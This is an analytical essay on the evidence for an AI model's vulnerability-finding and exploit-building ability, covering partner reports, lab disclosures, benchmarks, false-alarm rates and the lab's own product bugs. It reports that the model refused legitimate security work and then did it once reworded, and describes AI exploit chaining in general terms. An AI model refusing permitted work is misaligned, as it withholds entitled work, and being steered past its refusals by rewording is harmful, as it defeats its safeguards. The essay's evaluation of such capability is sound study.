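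Cloudflare also ran other leading models in the same harness, which makes the comparison fairer than most. Those models found "a fair number" of the same bugs and sometimes reasoned further than the team expected, but they tended to describe a bug without showing that an attacker could use it. Mythos Preview could combine several minor bugs into one serious attack, write the code for it, run it, and try again if it failed. Its advantage therefore seems to have been greater in showing that bugs could be exploited than in finding them.

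Cloudflare's results depended heavily on the harness, the software that directs the model. The company first tried an ordinary coding agent, and estimated that one session on a repository of 100,000 lines usefully covers perhaps a tenth of a percent of the places an attacker might try. It then built a system that runs about fifty agents at once, each looking for one kind of attack in one part of the code. Another agent, which cannot report bugs of its own, tries to disprove each finding, and a further check traces whether an attacker could reach the flaw from outside. Cloudflare tuned the system to report too much rather than too little. Code in C and C++, which let programmers handle memory directly, produced more false alarms than code in safer languages.

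Tenable, which sells software for managing security weaknesses, reports in *AI code security with Claude Mythos Preview* that 11 experts together spent over 500 hours and 40 billion tokens on testing in one month. After checking whether an attacker could reach each flaw and whether existing defences already blocked the attack, they found that only a fraction of the model's many findings were true exposures. Tenable does not give the number of findings or the fraction.

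Tenable's *30 days with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) gives the costs for one engineer, who ran the harness 71 times on 37 repositories in June. These runs cost about $41,718 at list prices. The median run cost $47, but the mean was $588 because a few deep searches of large services cost thousands of dollars each. If the rest of the 40 billion tokens cost the same on average, the total was about $165,000. Tenable hasn't said how many flaws it confirmed, so outsiders can't calculate the cost per flaw. The company claims that the technology makes one senior researcher as productive as five, but it doesn't describe how it measured this.

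Tenable compared Mythos Preview with older scanners, which apply fixed rules. The scanners are cheap to run and give the same results every time, while the number of flaws Mythos Preview reported and their severity rankings varied by as much as 30% between runs on the same code. Tenable still treats the older tools as the core of a security programme and uses the model for exploration. The model found the same kinds of flaws that a human tester would look for, but it found more of them and worked faster.

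Tenable ran three passes because each one missed some flaws. Each pass found about half as many new issues as the one before, and Tenable reasons that if the first finds half of all the flaws, three find nearly seven-eighths. But the halving doesn't show that the first pass found half of all the flaws. Three passes could find 40, 20 and 10 flaws, heading for a total of 80, even if the code contained another 100 that the model would never recognise, however many times it ran. Tenable acknowledges that it doesn't know whether its proven findings are most of the real bugs in its code.

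According to SC Media's *Rubrik rebuilds code review pipeline after AI model finds numerous security flaws* (2026), the model flagged so many potential issues that Rubrik, a data protection and recovery company, rebuilt its review process instead of adding reviewers. Rebuilding costs money, so the company presumably thought enough of the findings were real to justify the expense. But many false alarms would also overwhelm reviewers, and Rubrik did not disclose how many issues the model flagged or how many of them proved real.

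Whatschat's *5 Key Takeaways from Daniel Stenberg's Evaluation of Anthropic's Mythos AI* (2026), a second-hand summary, reports that Stenberg, who created the widely used data-transfer program curl, considered the excitement about Mythos mainly marketing after a test on curl. He thought it might be slightly better than other AI tools, but not enough to matter much. His scepticism was specific to Mythos, since he judged AI code analysers in general to be far better than traditional ones.

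Most of the other accounts come from firms with something to gain. Cloudflare recommends defences that sit between attackers and an application, and it sells them. Tenable recommends sorting findings carefully, which is its business. Both may be giving sound advice. Their praise for the model also warrants some scepticism, because partners that want early access to the next one have a reason to speak well of it.

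The companies' criticisms are more believable, especially when they don't help to sell anything. Cloudflare reported that Mythos Preview sometimes refused legitimate security work, then agreed to the same task when it was reworded. When Cloudflare let the model write its own patches, a few fixed the original bug but broke something else. Tenable's complaint that the model's output is noisy is weaker evidence, because Tenable helps customers sort through such output and so benefits from the noise.

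### Why a company might keep its flaws to itself

A list of a company's own serious flaws, with repairs that outsiders can examine, is a credible signal because it is hard to fake and may drive customers away. But attackers can read the list too. Anthropic follows the software industry's convention of describing a flaw 90 days after its discovery, or about 45 days after a patch becomes available if the patch comes sooner. Outsiders therefore get the best evidence about a new model months late. A repair can also reveal a flaw. Chrome's source code is public, so an attacker can study a fix and exploit the flaw before most users have the update. Fixes have typically taken weeks to reach users, and Google is trying out two security releases a week to shorten the delay.

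This makes a company's silence hard to interpret. It may never have searched, it may have found few flaws, or it may have found so many that it is still fixing them. Finding few flaws could mean that the code is good or that the model is poor at finding them.

Security is a better excuse for silence about a fixed flaw when users have to act to get the fix. Chrome users have to restart the browser, and some put it off for a long time. When a company repairs a website or a chatbot on its own servers, everybody can get the repaired version almost at once. A description of the old flaw then helps attackers much less, though it may point them towards similar mistakes elsewhere. Labs run chatbots and many other services on their own servers, so protecting users is a weak reason for them to stay silent for long about flaws they have already fixed there.

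Companies may feel less pressure to disclose flaws in their own websites. People expect a list of fixes with each security update they install, but they install nothing when a company repairs its website. Google publicly documents every security bug that reaches the stable version of Chrome, but for PageBreak it has given only a total and some examples. Outsiders also can't check the bugs that Google catches before they reach the stable version. In May 2026, its automated AI checks kept more than 20 vulnerabilities out of Chrome, which is good for users but leaves no public list of flaws.

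Publishing the number of flaws found is much safer than describing them. An attacker who learns that PageBreak found 500 flaws, or that Cloudflare found 2,000, still doesn't know where to look. Companies could report how many flaws people had confirmed, how serious they were and how many still needed repair. They could also publish hashes of the write-ups, as Anthropic did in April. If a company won't publish even a total, protecting users probably isn't its main reason. It may fear embarrassment or lawsuits, but it could have those fears whether its model was strong or weak. The missing total is therefore only slight evidence that the model failed, though it is a fair reason not to credit the company's claims.

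### Which counts say most about the model

The number of flaws a model finds is the number present multiplied by the share it detects. A model that finds 500 flaws could have detected half of 1,000 or a tenth of 5,000. If skilled people and good tools have already searched the code, they have removed most of the easy flaws, so a high count is more likely to reflect a good model. Readers also need to know whether anyone checked the findings and what another tool found in the same code.

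| Code | Heavily tested before? | Findings | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firefox | Yes | 271, all fixed | An older Claude model on an earlier release |
| Chrome | Yes | 1,072 fixed, but AI's share is not given | Earlier releases |
| curl | Yes | No count in the summary | Other AI tools, in general terms |
| Google's web applications | Varies | Over 500, each confirmed by a working attack | Applications built on a safer framework |
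| Cloudflare's systems | Unclear | About 2,000, which Cloudflare says it checked | Other models in the same harness, without counts |
| Tenable's code | Unclear | No count | Older scanners, mostly in words |
| OpenAI's internal code | Unclear | No count | None |

The Firefox result is the best of these. Only two releases separate the searches, so most of the 271 flaws were probably already there when Mozilla used the older model. If Tenable's experience is typical, neither random variation nor repeated searches would explain a tenfold difference. Its counts varied by up to 30% between runs. Each pass finds half as many new flaws as the last, so even unlimited passes would find only twice as many flaws as the first.

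A better harness could explain much more, given how little of a codebase Cloudflare's first attempts covered. Anthropic doesn't say in its update whether Mozilla used the same harness for both searches, or spent as much time and money on each. Some of the tenfold gain may therefore come from the work of Mozilla's engineers rather than from the new model.

Stenberg's verdict and Mozilla's result could both be right. curl is far smaller than a browser, and if earlier tools had left only three flaws that an AI could find, a model that found all three would look barely better than one that found two. His view also fits Cloudflare's observation that other models had found many of the same bugs. Mythos Preview's greater skill at building attacks would matter less to a maintainer who mainly wants a list of bugs to fix.

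None of this shows that the model is better than human experts. Cloudflare compares the model's reasoning to a senior researcher's, and Tenable compares the model to a skilled tester, but neither describes having people search the same code for the same length of time. The 13-year-old flaw in Chrome doesn't prove superhuman skill either, because it is unclear how many experts had looked closely at that code.

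A more convincing test would use one frozen version of a heavily tested program. The company would run the old and new tools on it with equal budgets, and experts would check the reports without knowing which tool had produced them. The company would also publish how long the checking took, because finding more flaws can take much more checking. If the old tool produced 100 reports, 60 of them correct, and the new one produced 300, 90 of them correct, the new tool would have found 50% more flaws, but the experts would have had three times as many reports to check.

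Google says a person used to need from five minutes to half an hour or more to assess a Chrome report. At half an hour each, checking the old tool's reports would take 50 hours and checking the new tool's would take 150. Each of the 30 extra flaws would therefore take more than three hours of an expert's time. That would be worthwhile for a flaw that lets an attacker read a user's files, but perhaps not for a minor one.

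## How reliable are the red-team results a lab publishes about its own model?

A lab's internal red team chooses which programs to attack, how many times to try, and which results to publish. Outsiders can often check its successes, such as when a software maker repairs a flaw and credits the finder. They seldom learn how often the model failed or reported a flaw that didn't exist. Anthropic's reports on Claude Mythos Preview are a useful case because the company has kept publishing figures since April 2026, so readers can check the early ones against later ones.

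### From 198 reports to 1,752

Anthropic's April claim of thousands of serious flaws was an extrapolation. Carlini and colleagues say that hired security experts had manually reviewed 198 of the model's reports. The experts' severity ratings matched the model's exactly in 89% of cases and were within one level in 98%. The researchers wrote that if the remaining findings were similar, they would include more than a thousand critical flaws and thousands of high-severity ones.

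The sample of 198 reports was large enough. If they had been chosen at random, the margin of error on the 89% would be about four percentage points. But Anthropic's practice was to send the experts the most severe findings, so these reports probably weren't typical. The model and an expert can also agree on severity by chance. If each rated 90% of flaws "high" and 10% "critical" without looking at the code, they would agree 82% of the time.

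In May, Anthropic published better figures from its scan of more than 1,000 open-source projects. Mythos Preview had reported 23,019 candidate flaws and rated 6,202 of them high or critical. Six independent security firms, and in a few cases Anthropic itself, had checked 1,752 of those 6,202. They found that 1,587 (90.6%) were real and confirmed 1,094 (62.4%) as high or critical. The other 493 real flaws were less serious than the model had rated them, and 165 candidates were false alarms.

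The model's severity ratings looked worse in May than in April. In May, reviewers moved 31% of the flaws below "high", even excluding false alarms, whereas in April they changed the rating in only 11% of reports. The April reports may have come from different software, which could explain part of the gap. Still, the 89% of April reports with unchanged ratings is too optimistic an estimate of the model's general accuracy.

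The claim of "thousands" held up better. Anthropic applied the 62.4% rate to all 6,202 findings and expected nearly 3,900 serious flaws. If reviewers had started with the most promising reports and confirmed only 40% of the rest, the total would still be about 2,900. It would fall below 2,000 only if they confirmed fewer than about 20% of the rest.

It also matters who does the reviewing. Anthropic hired the experts who checked the April reports. A software maker's rating is more persuasive than a contractor's, because the maker has no obvious reason to exaggerate the flaws in its own product. In March, *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) described flaws that the older Claude Opus 4.6 had found in the browser. There were only 22, but Mozilla itself rated 14 of them high-severity.

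People can't check findings as fast as the model produces them. By October, Anthropic's models had produced more than 29,000 candidate flaws, and the company had manually reviewed about 6,000 of them, according to its *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026). The larger number mostly measures how long the company has run its models, so the number of confirmed flaws is more useful to readers.

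Repairs are further behind. Todd's *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part* reports a count by VulnCheck, a firm that helps companies decide which flaws to fix first. Of 26,153 findings, Anthropic had listed 2,736 in its public ledger and marked 202 as fixed. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) reports that a later VulnCheck review counted 217 fixed and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to maintainers, so about 4% had been fixed.

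The low fix rate is poor evidence that the flaws aren't real. Volunteers maintain much of this software, and some had asked Anthropic to slow down because they needed more time to write patches. Maintainers also fix some flaws without announcing it. If they have time to repair only one reported flaw in 25, the ledger will look much the same whether 90% of the reports are correct or only half. The 217 fixes set a minimum for the number of real flaws, because somebody outside Anthropic thought each one was worth a change to the code.

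VulnCheck also found that attackers had used only two of 300 flaws discovered by Anthropic or its Glasswing partners. This doesn't contradict the severity ratings either, because a rating describes the damage a flaw could do, and attackers ignore nearly all flaws, including those that humans find.

### One false alarm in eleven

Ten days after the April announcement, Bruce Schneier and David Lie complained in *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, published on Schneier on Security, that the public had seen only "a highlight reel of spectacular successes". Anthropic had not disclosed how often the model reported bugs in sound code. Schneier and Lie noted that other researchers had tested similar models and found that an AI able to detect nearly every real bug also reports plausible but nonexistent ones in patched code.

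Anthropic's May figures partly address this complaint. Reviewers rejected 165 of 1,752 findings, or about one in eleven. However, the essay's complaint was about the model's unfiltered output, and in the April procedure another copy of Mythos Preview first judged whether each reported bug was "real and interesting". The filtered rate is the relevant one for a customer who would use the same filter, but it covers only the findings that the model rated high or critical and leaves out the other 16,817.

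The true-positive rate also depends on the code. In curl, which people and other AI tools had already searched thoroughly, Mythos Preview reported one real flaw of low severity and four false alarms, so 20% of its reports were correct, compared with 90.6% in the open-source scan. The rate can vary this much even if the number of false alarms stays the same. If the model raised four false alarms in every program, 90% of its reports would be correct in a program where it found 36 real flaws, and 20% would be correct where it found one. A lab can therefore raise its true-positive rate by choosing software that hasn't been searched thoroughly.

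Reliability also depends on the kind of flaw. Many of the bugs in Anthropic's April report are memory errors, in which a program reads or writes memory it shouldn't. An automatic tool can detect such an error when it happens, so the model can test a suspected bug before reporting it. Anthropic once sent Mozilla 112 bugs of this kind that Opus 4.6 had found in Firefox, and all of them were real.

Logic bugs are harder to confirm because the program runs normally but breaks its own rules, for example by letting somebody log in without a password. Carlini and colleagues concede that their nearly perfect check isn't available for these bugs, although they still judged the model reliable at distinguishing what a program should do from what it actually does. In December, Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) compared four ways of using language models to find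 logic bugs and reported that the simplest worked best. This comparison is more informative than a list of successes because it also shows which methods did worse. It would help if Anthropic published separate false-alarm rates for memory errors and logic bugs, since a good overall rate could hide a poor one for logic bugs.

### Two bugs and 250 attempts

Anthropic also tested whether Mythos Preview could turn known flaws into working attacks. The system card describes 250 attempts using 50 Firefox flaws that Mozilla had already fixed. The model succeeded fully in 72.4% of the attempts. Without the two most exploitable flaws, its success rate was 4.4%.

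People also quote 181 successes and 84% for this test, and all the figures are consistent. Carlini and colleagues report that the model built a working attack 181 times and got partway in 29 more attempts. Out of 250 attempts, 181 is exactly 72.4%, and 181 plus 29 is exactly 84%, so the higher percentage appears to include the partial successes.

The fall to 4.4% shows that the model was repeatedly using the same two flaws. It must have been free to choose which flaw to use, because if it had been confined to one flaw at a time, with five attempts at each, the two best flaws could have produced at most ten of the 181 successes.

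This freedom can greatly raise a model's score without any change in its skill. Suppose a model can always exploit two of the 50 flaws and never the other 48. If the testers assign it one flaw at a time, it succeeds in 4% of attempts. If it can pick any flaw, it succeeds every time.

By the usual formula, which assumes that attempts are independent, the 72.4% result from 250 attempts has a margin of error of five to six points. Most of these attempts were repeated tries at the same two flaws, so the narrow margin applies only to how dependably the model exploits those two. To predict how it would do against another browser, we would need to know whether that browser contains a flaw that is as easy to exploit, and we couldn't learn that from more attempts on Firefox.

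An attacker needs only one way in, so a browser maker has good reason to worry about the 72.4% figure. The 4.4% figure is more useful for judging how many different flaws the model can exploit.

The test still shows a large advance on Opus 4.6, which succeeded twice. But neither model attacked a complete browser, because the test setup left out Firefox's sandbox, which limits the damage when an attacker takes over part of the program. Anthropic had said that the browser's other defences would have stopped Opus 4.6's attacks.

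### Tests that outsiders designed or ran

*Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports results from ExploitBench, a benchmark that avoids the problem of the two easy bugs by counting flaws instead of attempts. Seunghyun Lee and David Brumley of Carnegie Mellon University and the security company Bugcrowd built it from 41 repaired flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. A program scores each attack, with no human or AI judge. Mythos Preview gained the highest level of control with 21 of the 41 flaws. No other model did so with any flaw in the same harness, though one did with two flaws in a proprietary harness. If we excluded two of Mythos Preview's successes as too easy, 19 would remain.

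Anthropic ran its own models on this benchmark, then gave all the results and transcripts to Lee and Brumley, who verified them. A transcript is a full record of what the model wrote and did, so people who know the test well can read it to see whether the model built the attack or cheated.

However, transcripts can't prove that the lab submitted every run. If a model has a 30% chance of exploiting a flaw in one try, it has about a 66% chance of succeeding at least once in three tries. If the lab secretly makes six tries and submits the best three, the chance that they include a success rises to 88%, even though every transcript is genuine. There is no sign that Anthropic did this. Benchmark authors could rule it out by running the tests themselves.

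The public has less evidence than Lee and Brumley had. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) notes that full ExploitBench runs are available online for the other models, but not for the version of Mythos Preview that Anthropic gave to its partners. Epoch had to take that version's scores from the benchmark's website.

ExploitGym, built by researchers at several universities with contributions from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, is much larger, with 898 repaired flaws. Each model gets two hours per flaw to break in and retrieve a secret code. Mythos Preview retrieved the code 226 times, but in 69 of those cases it used a different flaw from the one under test. Those cases didn't count, so it scored 157, compared with 15 for Opus 4.6. Counting all 226 would have overstated Mythos Preview's score by 44%.

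Anthropic ran these tests too, and Cheng and colleagues do not say whether ExploitGym's creators checked the transcripts. An AI judge decided which flaw the model had used. The success rate is also less certain than the number of successes. The 157 successes are 17% of all the flaws, but the benchmark's creators told Epoch that only 60 to 70% of the flaws permit such an attack in the default setup. If 65% do, Mythos Preview exploited about 27% of the flaws it could have.

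The most independent test in Epoch's review came from the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body with access to the model. In one of the institute's simulated computer networks, Mythos Preview completed a whole attack in three of ten attempts, and no other model completed one. With only ten attempts, the true success rate could be anywhere from about 7% to 65%. But Anthropic didn't choose which attempts to count, so this small result is better evidence than many larger ones.

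### Could a cheaper model have found the same flaws?

AISLE, a security start-up, tested small public models on several of the flaws that Anthropic had showcased in April, and reported that the models could recognise them. Schneier and Lie cited this result in their essay as a reason to doubt how much of an advance Mythos was. Defenders of Anthropic replied that AISLE had given the models the relevant code, whereas Mythos Preview had to search for it.

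The reply has force because a test that uses only flawed code can't measure false alarms. Suppose a program has 10,000 short pieces of code, ten of which contain a flaw. A small model flags nine of the ten but also wrongly flags 5% of the sound pieces. If testers give it only the ten flawed pieces, it scores 90%. If they give it the whole program, it raises about 500 false alarms along with the nine correct reports, so fewer than one report in 50 is correct.

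Searching is expensive, too. Carlini and colleagues ran Mythos Preview about a thousand times on the OpenBSD operating system, for a total of less than $20,000, and it found the 27-year-old flaw and several dozen other things. The run that found the old flaw cost under $50, but as they point out, nobody could have known in advance which run that would be. AISLE's models started at the place where that search ended. A fairer test would give AISLE's models a $20,000 budget and have them search all of OpenBSD.

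Still, the reply doesn't refute AISLE's finding. Anthropic's harness narrowed the search by having Claude rank the files in a project and then assigning each copy of the model a different file. Somebody could build a harness that shows a cheap model every piece of a program and passes whatever it flags to a better, more expensive model for checking. If that worked, the cheap model would do most of the searching and the expensive one would only need to weed out mistakes. AISLE's result is some evidence that spotting a flaw is no longer the part of the skill that few models have.

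### Better at attacking, less clearly at searching

Epoch AI reached a similar conclusion in June, after reviewing the public evidence on both skills. It combined about fifteen security benchmarks into one index to measure how well models exploit flaws. On that index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval from 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was only two or three months ahead.

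Some sceptics had said that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were about equal. They were partly right, because some testers had used an early version of Mythos Preview that was close to GPT-5.5. Several benchmarks were also too easy to separate the later version from GPT-5.5. Such confusion is a recurring risk with unreleased models, because people can use the same name for different versions.

Epoch found no good benchmark for discovering flaws. Epoch explains that in CyberGym, the model receives a description of each flaw and has to make the program crash. A high score therefore shows that a model can reproduce a flaw somebody else has found. Anthropic's October announcement nonetheless calls CyberGym a "vulnerability-finding" benchmark and reports that language models' scores rose from under 20% at the start of 2025 to over 85% in 2026.

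Epoch instead counted the high- and critical-severity flaws that 21 organisations recorded each month. In April the count was 142% above its 2025 level, and in May it was 262% above, or about 3.6 times that level. However, Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in free use of its models through Project Glasswing, so companies were also searching much harder. If they searched five times as much as before, an older model might have produced the same increase.

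Epoch thought that Mythos Preview might be as good as an elite security researcher at finding flaws, but that earlier models had already been very good at it. It thought Mythos Preview had clearer advantages in raising fewer false alarms and judging better which flaws matter. Anthropic's May figures cast some doubt on that judgment, because reviewers downgraded nearly a third of the real flaws. Older models may have been even worse, but the May figures don't include them.

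### Sealed in advance

The April report included hashes so that readers could later check documents Anthropic could not yet publish. Carlini and colleagues listed 15 hashes, covering attacks or flaw reports for web browsers, operating systems, cryptography software and a smartphone. They promised to publish each document within 135 days of reporting the flaw to those responsible for the software. For flaws Anthropic had reported by the day of the announcement, that deadline fell on or before 20 August.

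They acknowledged that a hash doesn't reveal what a document contains, and that the document "could be empty". Even a matching hash can't show that the model wrote the document without help.

Hashes can also mislead if a lab doesn't have to reveal what each one stands for. A lab could publish hashes of 100 guesses about where flaws might be, wait to see which were right, and reveal only those. Anthropic reduced this risk by publishing a fixed list and promising to release every item on it, so anyone can count the items it hasn't released.

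A document must match its hash exactly. One of the 15 hashed documents describes a way to bypass a smartphone's lock screen, and another describes a remote attack that disables an operating system. Anthropic's October report includes one attack of each kind. These may be the same attacks, but only an April document that produces the April hash would prove it.

Anthropic picked these 15 findings for discussion, so even if all of them prove sound, readers can't infer much about the thousands of others. Anthropic could have sealed every finding in a numbered list. After the deadline, an outsider rather than Anthropic could then draw 100 numbers at random and have experts check those reports. If 90 were real, readers would know the true-positive rate to within about six percentage points. Apart from the checking, this would cost Anthropic little money.

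### What the autumn reports let outsiders check

Hashes matter less once software makers have repaired a flaw, because outsiders can then study the repair. Anthropic's *Discovering and exploiting vulnerabilities in critical, real-world software with Claude* (2026), published on 27 October, describes five attacks built with an unreleased research model. Anthropic reported every flaw to the software's makers and waited for the fix before publishing. The Hacker News looked for public traces of each flaw for its article *Anthropic's Unreleased AI Model Chains Flaws* (2026).

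| Target | What the attack achieved | What outsiders can find |
|---|---|---|
| Chrome | Ran code on a computer outside the browser's protections | Google's fix of 20 October |
| Safari | Let a website read private data from other sites | Apple's fix of 29 June |
| Android | Copied data from a locked phone in the attacker's hands | No public record, though Anthropic says Google has fixed it |
| Windows | Crashed certain servers over the network | A fix from April, in a record that names no finder |
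| Linux | Took full control of certain servers over the network | A fix of 15 October |

Apple and Google both credit Anthropic and Claude for specific repairs. In its notes for one version of Chrome, Google names an Anthropic researcher, "assisted by Claude". Anthropic says it reported 62 serious flaws that Google had fixed by that version, but Google doesn't credit it with all of them in the notes. Google competes with Anthropic but also owns a stake in it, so its credit is not fully independent. The fixes themselves are better evidence, because Chrome's source code is public and anyone can study the changes.

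The credits don't show how much of the work the model did alone. Anthropic says the model needed only "initial prompting" and "little human involvement", but doesn't break down what people did at each step. The April report was more precise about some attacks. It said that nobody helped with one attack on the FreeBSD operating system after the first request. For some browser attacks, it said that the model found and combined the flaws by itself and that researchers then worked with it to make the attack more serious. Anthropic could have given the same detail in October, along with the number of messages people sent and the number of failed attempts.

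One of Anthropic's October results is more impressive because the company had admitted a failure in April. After several thousand scans of Linux, Mythos Preview had found flaws that an attacker could reach over a network but had failed to exploit any of them. In October the newer model did exploit Linux over a network, at least on servers with a particular feature switched on. Without the April report, readers could not tell whether this was new.

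An outside firm's result suggests that Anthropic's lead over public models may be short. XBOW, a security company, took six days to build an attack on Chrome from three flaws with help from a public OpenAI model, according to The Hacker News' *Researchers Used a Public OpenAI Model* (2026). The attack ran code on Windows, and Google has since fixed all three flaws. XBOW's staff are specialists, so the result doesn't show that the public model could have worked with as little help as Anthropic describes. But it makes Anthropic's claim easier to believe, because another company achieved something similar with a different model.

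Other autumn results need more careful reading. Constantin (2026), in *Claude flagged 493 issues reducing the attack surface of OSS code*, reports on a search of 25 open-source projects for code that attackers shouldn't be able to reach but can. Claude flagged 493 issues, including a conflict between two settings that had gone unnoticed for 21 years. The article's headline describes these as 493 "flaws". But this is a count of what the model flagged, so it is comparable to the 23,019 candidates from May, not the 1,094 that reviewers confirmed as serious.

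Anthropic's *Finding and fixing an 18-year-old vulnerability in server firmware* (2026) followed on 30 November. The flaw was in EDK II, an open-source project that most server firmware is based on. This firmware starts a machine before its operating system loads. Anyone can inspect the fix, although it could take months to reach machines in use. Anthropic says it found the flaw "working with" an internal model, so it is again unclear how much of the work the model did.

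Schneier and Lie also predicted in their essay that Mythos would do worst on software unlike its training data, such as that in medical devices and industrial controls. The EDK II find bears on this prediction because firmware is somewhat closer to such software. But EDK II is public and widely used, so the models may well have seen its code in training, and success there is weak evidence of how they would do on a hospital's infusion pump.

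## Why does a lab with a strong coding model still ship bugs?

In the two weeks before Anthropic announced that Mythos Preview could find flaws in every major operating system, the company made two embarrassing mistakes with its own software. On 26 March 2026, Fortune reported that Anthropic had left close to 3,000 internal files open to the public, including a draft announcement of the new model. Five days later, Anthropic released a version of Claude Code that exposed about 500,000 lines of the tool's source code, according to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool’s source code*. The company had made a similar mistake in February 2025.

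Within days of the source leak, the security firm Adversa AI reported a serious flaw in Claude Code. Rules that customers had set to block certain commands could fail without warning, according to SecurityWeek's *Critical Vulnerability in Claude Code Emerges Days After Source Leak* (2026). Newport remarked that Anthropic must have forgotten to use Mythos to clean up its own software. A post on Reddit's r/LocalLLaMA made much the same point.

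Anthropic had Claude Code's source code, the engineers who wrote it, and the model before almost anyone else. The product was earning money at a rate of more than $2.5 billion a year, so the company had a strong reason to protect it. In a post quoted in LWN's *Firefox*, Mozilla wrote that it had found no category of flaw that humans can find and Mythos Preview can't. A lab chooses which successes to publicise but has much less control over which of its bugs outsiders discover, so bugs are one of the few kinds of evidence about its use of its own AI that it hasn't selected.

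The news site tokenfeed was too quick to dismiss the Reddit post as a misconception. It argued that fixing a large product takes reproduction steps, test environments and human judgment as well as a model, but Anthropic says Claude already does much of this work, so it is fair to ask why the results don't look better.

### How surprising is a bug?

Suppose again that 30 of 100 labs have strong coding models. Nearly every large program has serious bugs, so perhaps 95% of the labs with strong models and 99% of the others will have one become public in a given year. On average, that is 28.5 labs with strong models and 69.3 without. An outsider who hears about a serious bug should therefore lower their estimate that the lab's model is strong only from 30% to about 29%.

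A spotless year would be much more informative, but hardly any lab would have one. Only 1.5 strong labs and 0.7 weak ones would, so the chance that such a lab has a strong model would be about 68%.

Critics could reply that Anthropic has had many bugs, not just one. The number of bugs depends on how many changes the company makes to its software as well as on how good each change is. Suppose a team makes 1,000 changes a month and 5% of them introduce a bug that reaches customers, for a total of 50 bugs. The team then adopts a model that cuts the rate to 2% and makes 8,000 changes a month, in line with the eightfold rise in merged code that Anthropic reported. Customers now meet 160 new bugs a month, so the product seems to be getting worse even though each change is less than half as likely to introduce a bug.

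To keep the total at 50, the team would have to cut the rate to about 0.6%. If it kept making 1,000 changes instead, the better rate would leave customers with only 20 new bugs. The team decides how much of the model's help to use for speed and how much for quality, so a buggy product may reflect the company's priorities more than its model's ability. Claude Code changes fast. Its version number went from 2.1.88 on 31 March to 2.1.116 on 20 April.

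The programmer Luu writes in *How well do agents use test/verification techniques?* that software across the industry seems to be getting worse, even though coding agents have made it easier than ever to reach a given standard of quality. Luu suspects that developers' default ways of working with agents are to blame.

### Which mistakes could the model have caught?

A search of Claude Code's source for flaws would not have prevented either leak. The 3,000 files were in a place where the public could read them, and the source code leaked because Anthropic uploaded it along with the finished program. Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, blamed a manual step in the release process, according to ITPro's *‘There was a manual deploy step that should have been better automated’*.

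Under this explanation, the model did not miss a flaw, but the mistake is still awkward for a company that sells automation. A mediocre model could have written a short script to list the files in each release, and that script would probably have caught the mistake. The leak is therefore poor evidence about how good Anthropic's best model was. It does show that people at Anthropic had not automated a simple and important check, even after the leak of February 2025.

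The flaw Adversa reported was in the code, so Newport's question does apply to it. But Adversa AI's *Critical Claude Code vulnerability* (2026) reports that the same codebase already contained a corrected version of the faulty check, which Anthropic had not switched on in the public version. If a model had found the flaw, it would have alerted the engineers to a problem they had, in effect, already solved. Anthropic seems to have fixed the flaw by 4 April.

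We also need to know which model Anthropic was using, and on which code. Its researchers had Mythos Preview in March, but the searches it publicised that spring were of other people's software, such as Firefox and OpenBSD. In its account of a bug that reached Claude Code's customers in March, the company mentions testing only Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 as reviewers. Bugs from March are therefore mainly evidence about the tools Anthropic used for routine review, and only weak evidence about Mythos Preview.

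That is a better defense of the model than of the company. A thousand searches of OpenBSD had cost less than $20,000, so Anthropic could easily have afforded a search of Claude Code, which runs on its customers' computers.

### Three changes in seven weeks

Customers spent much of March and April 2026 complaining that Claude Code had got worse. On 23 April Anthropic published a postmortem, which is an engineering team's account of what went wrong. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three separate changes to the product:

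| Change | In effect | What customers noticed | What Anthropic's checks had shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower default setting for how long Claude thinks | 4 March to 7 April | Claude seemed less intelligent | Slightly lower intelligence and much shorter waits on most tasks |
| Removal of Claude's old reasoning from sessions idle for over an hour | 26 March to 10 April | Claude was forgetful, repeated itself and chose odd tools | No problem, in reviews, tests or staff use |
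| An instruction to keep replies short | 16 to 20 April | Claude wrote worse code | No decline over several weeks; a broader test later showed a 3% drop |

Only the change to idle sessions involved a programming bug. Claude Code normally keeps a record of Claude's reasoning so Claude can see why it made its earlier edits. To make returning to an old session cheaper for customers, Anthropic meant to delete the older reasoning once, when the customer came back, but the program kept deleting reasoning every turn for the rest of the session. Claude kept working with less and less memory of why it was acting as it did. Anthropic believes the bug also made customers use up their allowances faster, because the system could no longer reuse stored text.

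The bug got past several human and automated code reviews, two kinds of tests, automated verification, and dogfooding. Even once engineers were looking for it, they took more than a week to find and confirm the cause. An experiment running only inside Anthropic made the problem harder to reproduce. A separate change to how Claude Code displayed its reasoning also hid the bug in most command-line sessions, so engineers missed it even when they tested the public version.

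Anthropic then gave the faulty change to Claude to review again. Opus 4.7 found the bug when it could see all the relevant code, but Opus 4.6 did not. This suggests that a better model would have helped, but only if somebody had also given it the right files. However, this is a single example, which Anthropic chose because it knew the change contained a bug, and the company doesn't say how often Opus 4.7 raises false alarms.

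The shorter thinking time and shorter replies were deliberate decisions that had worse effects than Anthropic expected. A perfect code reviewer would have approved both changes because the code worked as intended. Better coding ability can't prevent a company from choosing a setting that its customers dislike.

The postmortem is fairly credible, because a company that sells automated code review gains little by admitting that its own reviews failed. The admission did the company less harm than it might have, though, because customers had been complaining in public for weeks.

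### Staff are unusual customers

Anthropic began looking into the complaints in early March, but at first neither its evaluations nor its employees' use of Claude Code reproduced the problems. Many employees had been using a version for testing new features, so one of Anthropic's remedies was to have more of them use exactly the same version as the public.

A small difference between the staff and customer versions of a product can hide a common bug from staff. Suppose one session in ten goes idle for an hour before the user comes back, and the bug spoils every such session for customers. It would then spoil 10,000 of every 100,000 customer sessions. If the staff version hides the bug nine times out of ten, it would spoil only one staff session in a hundred. An employee who runs five sessions a day would see it about once a month, and would probably mistake it for normal variation in Claude's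 output.

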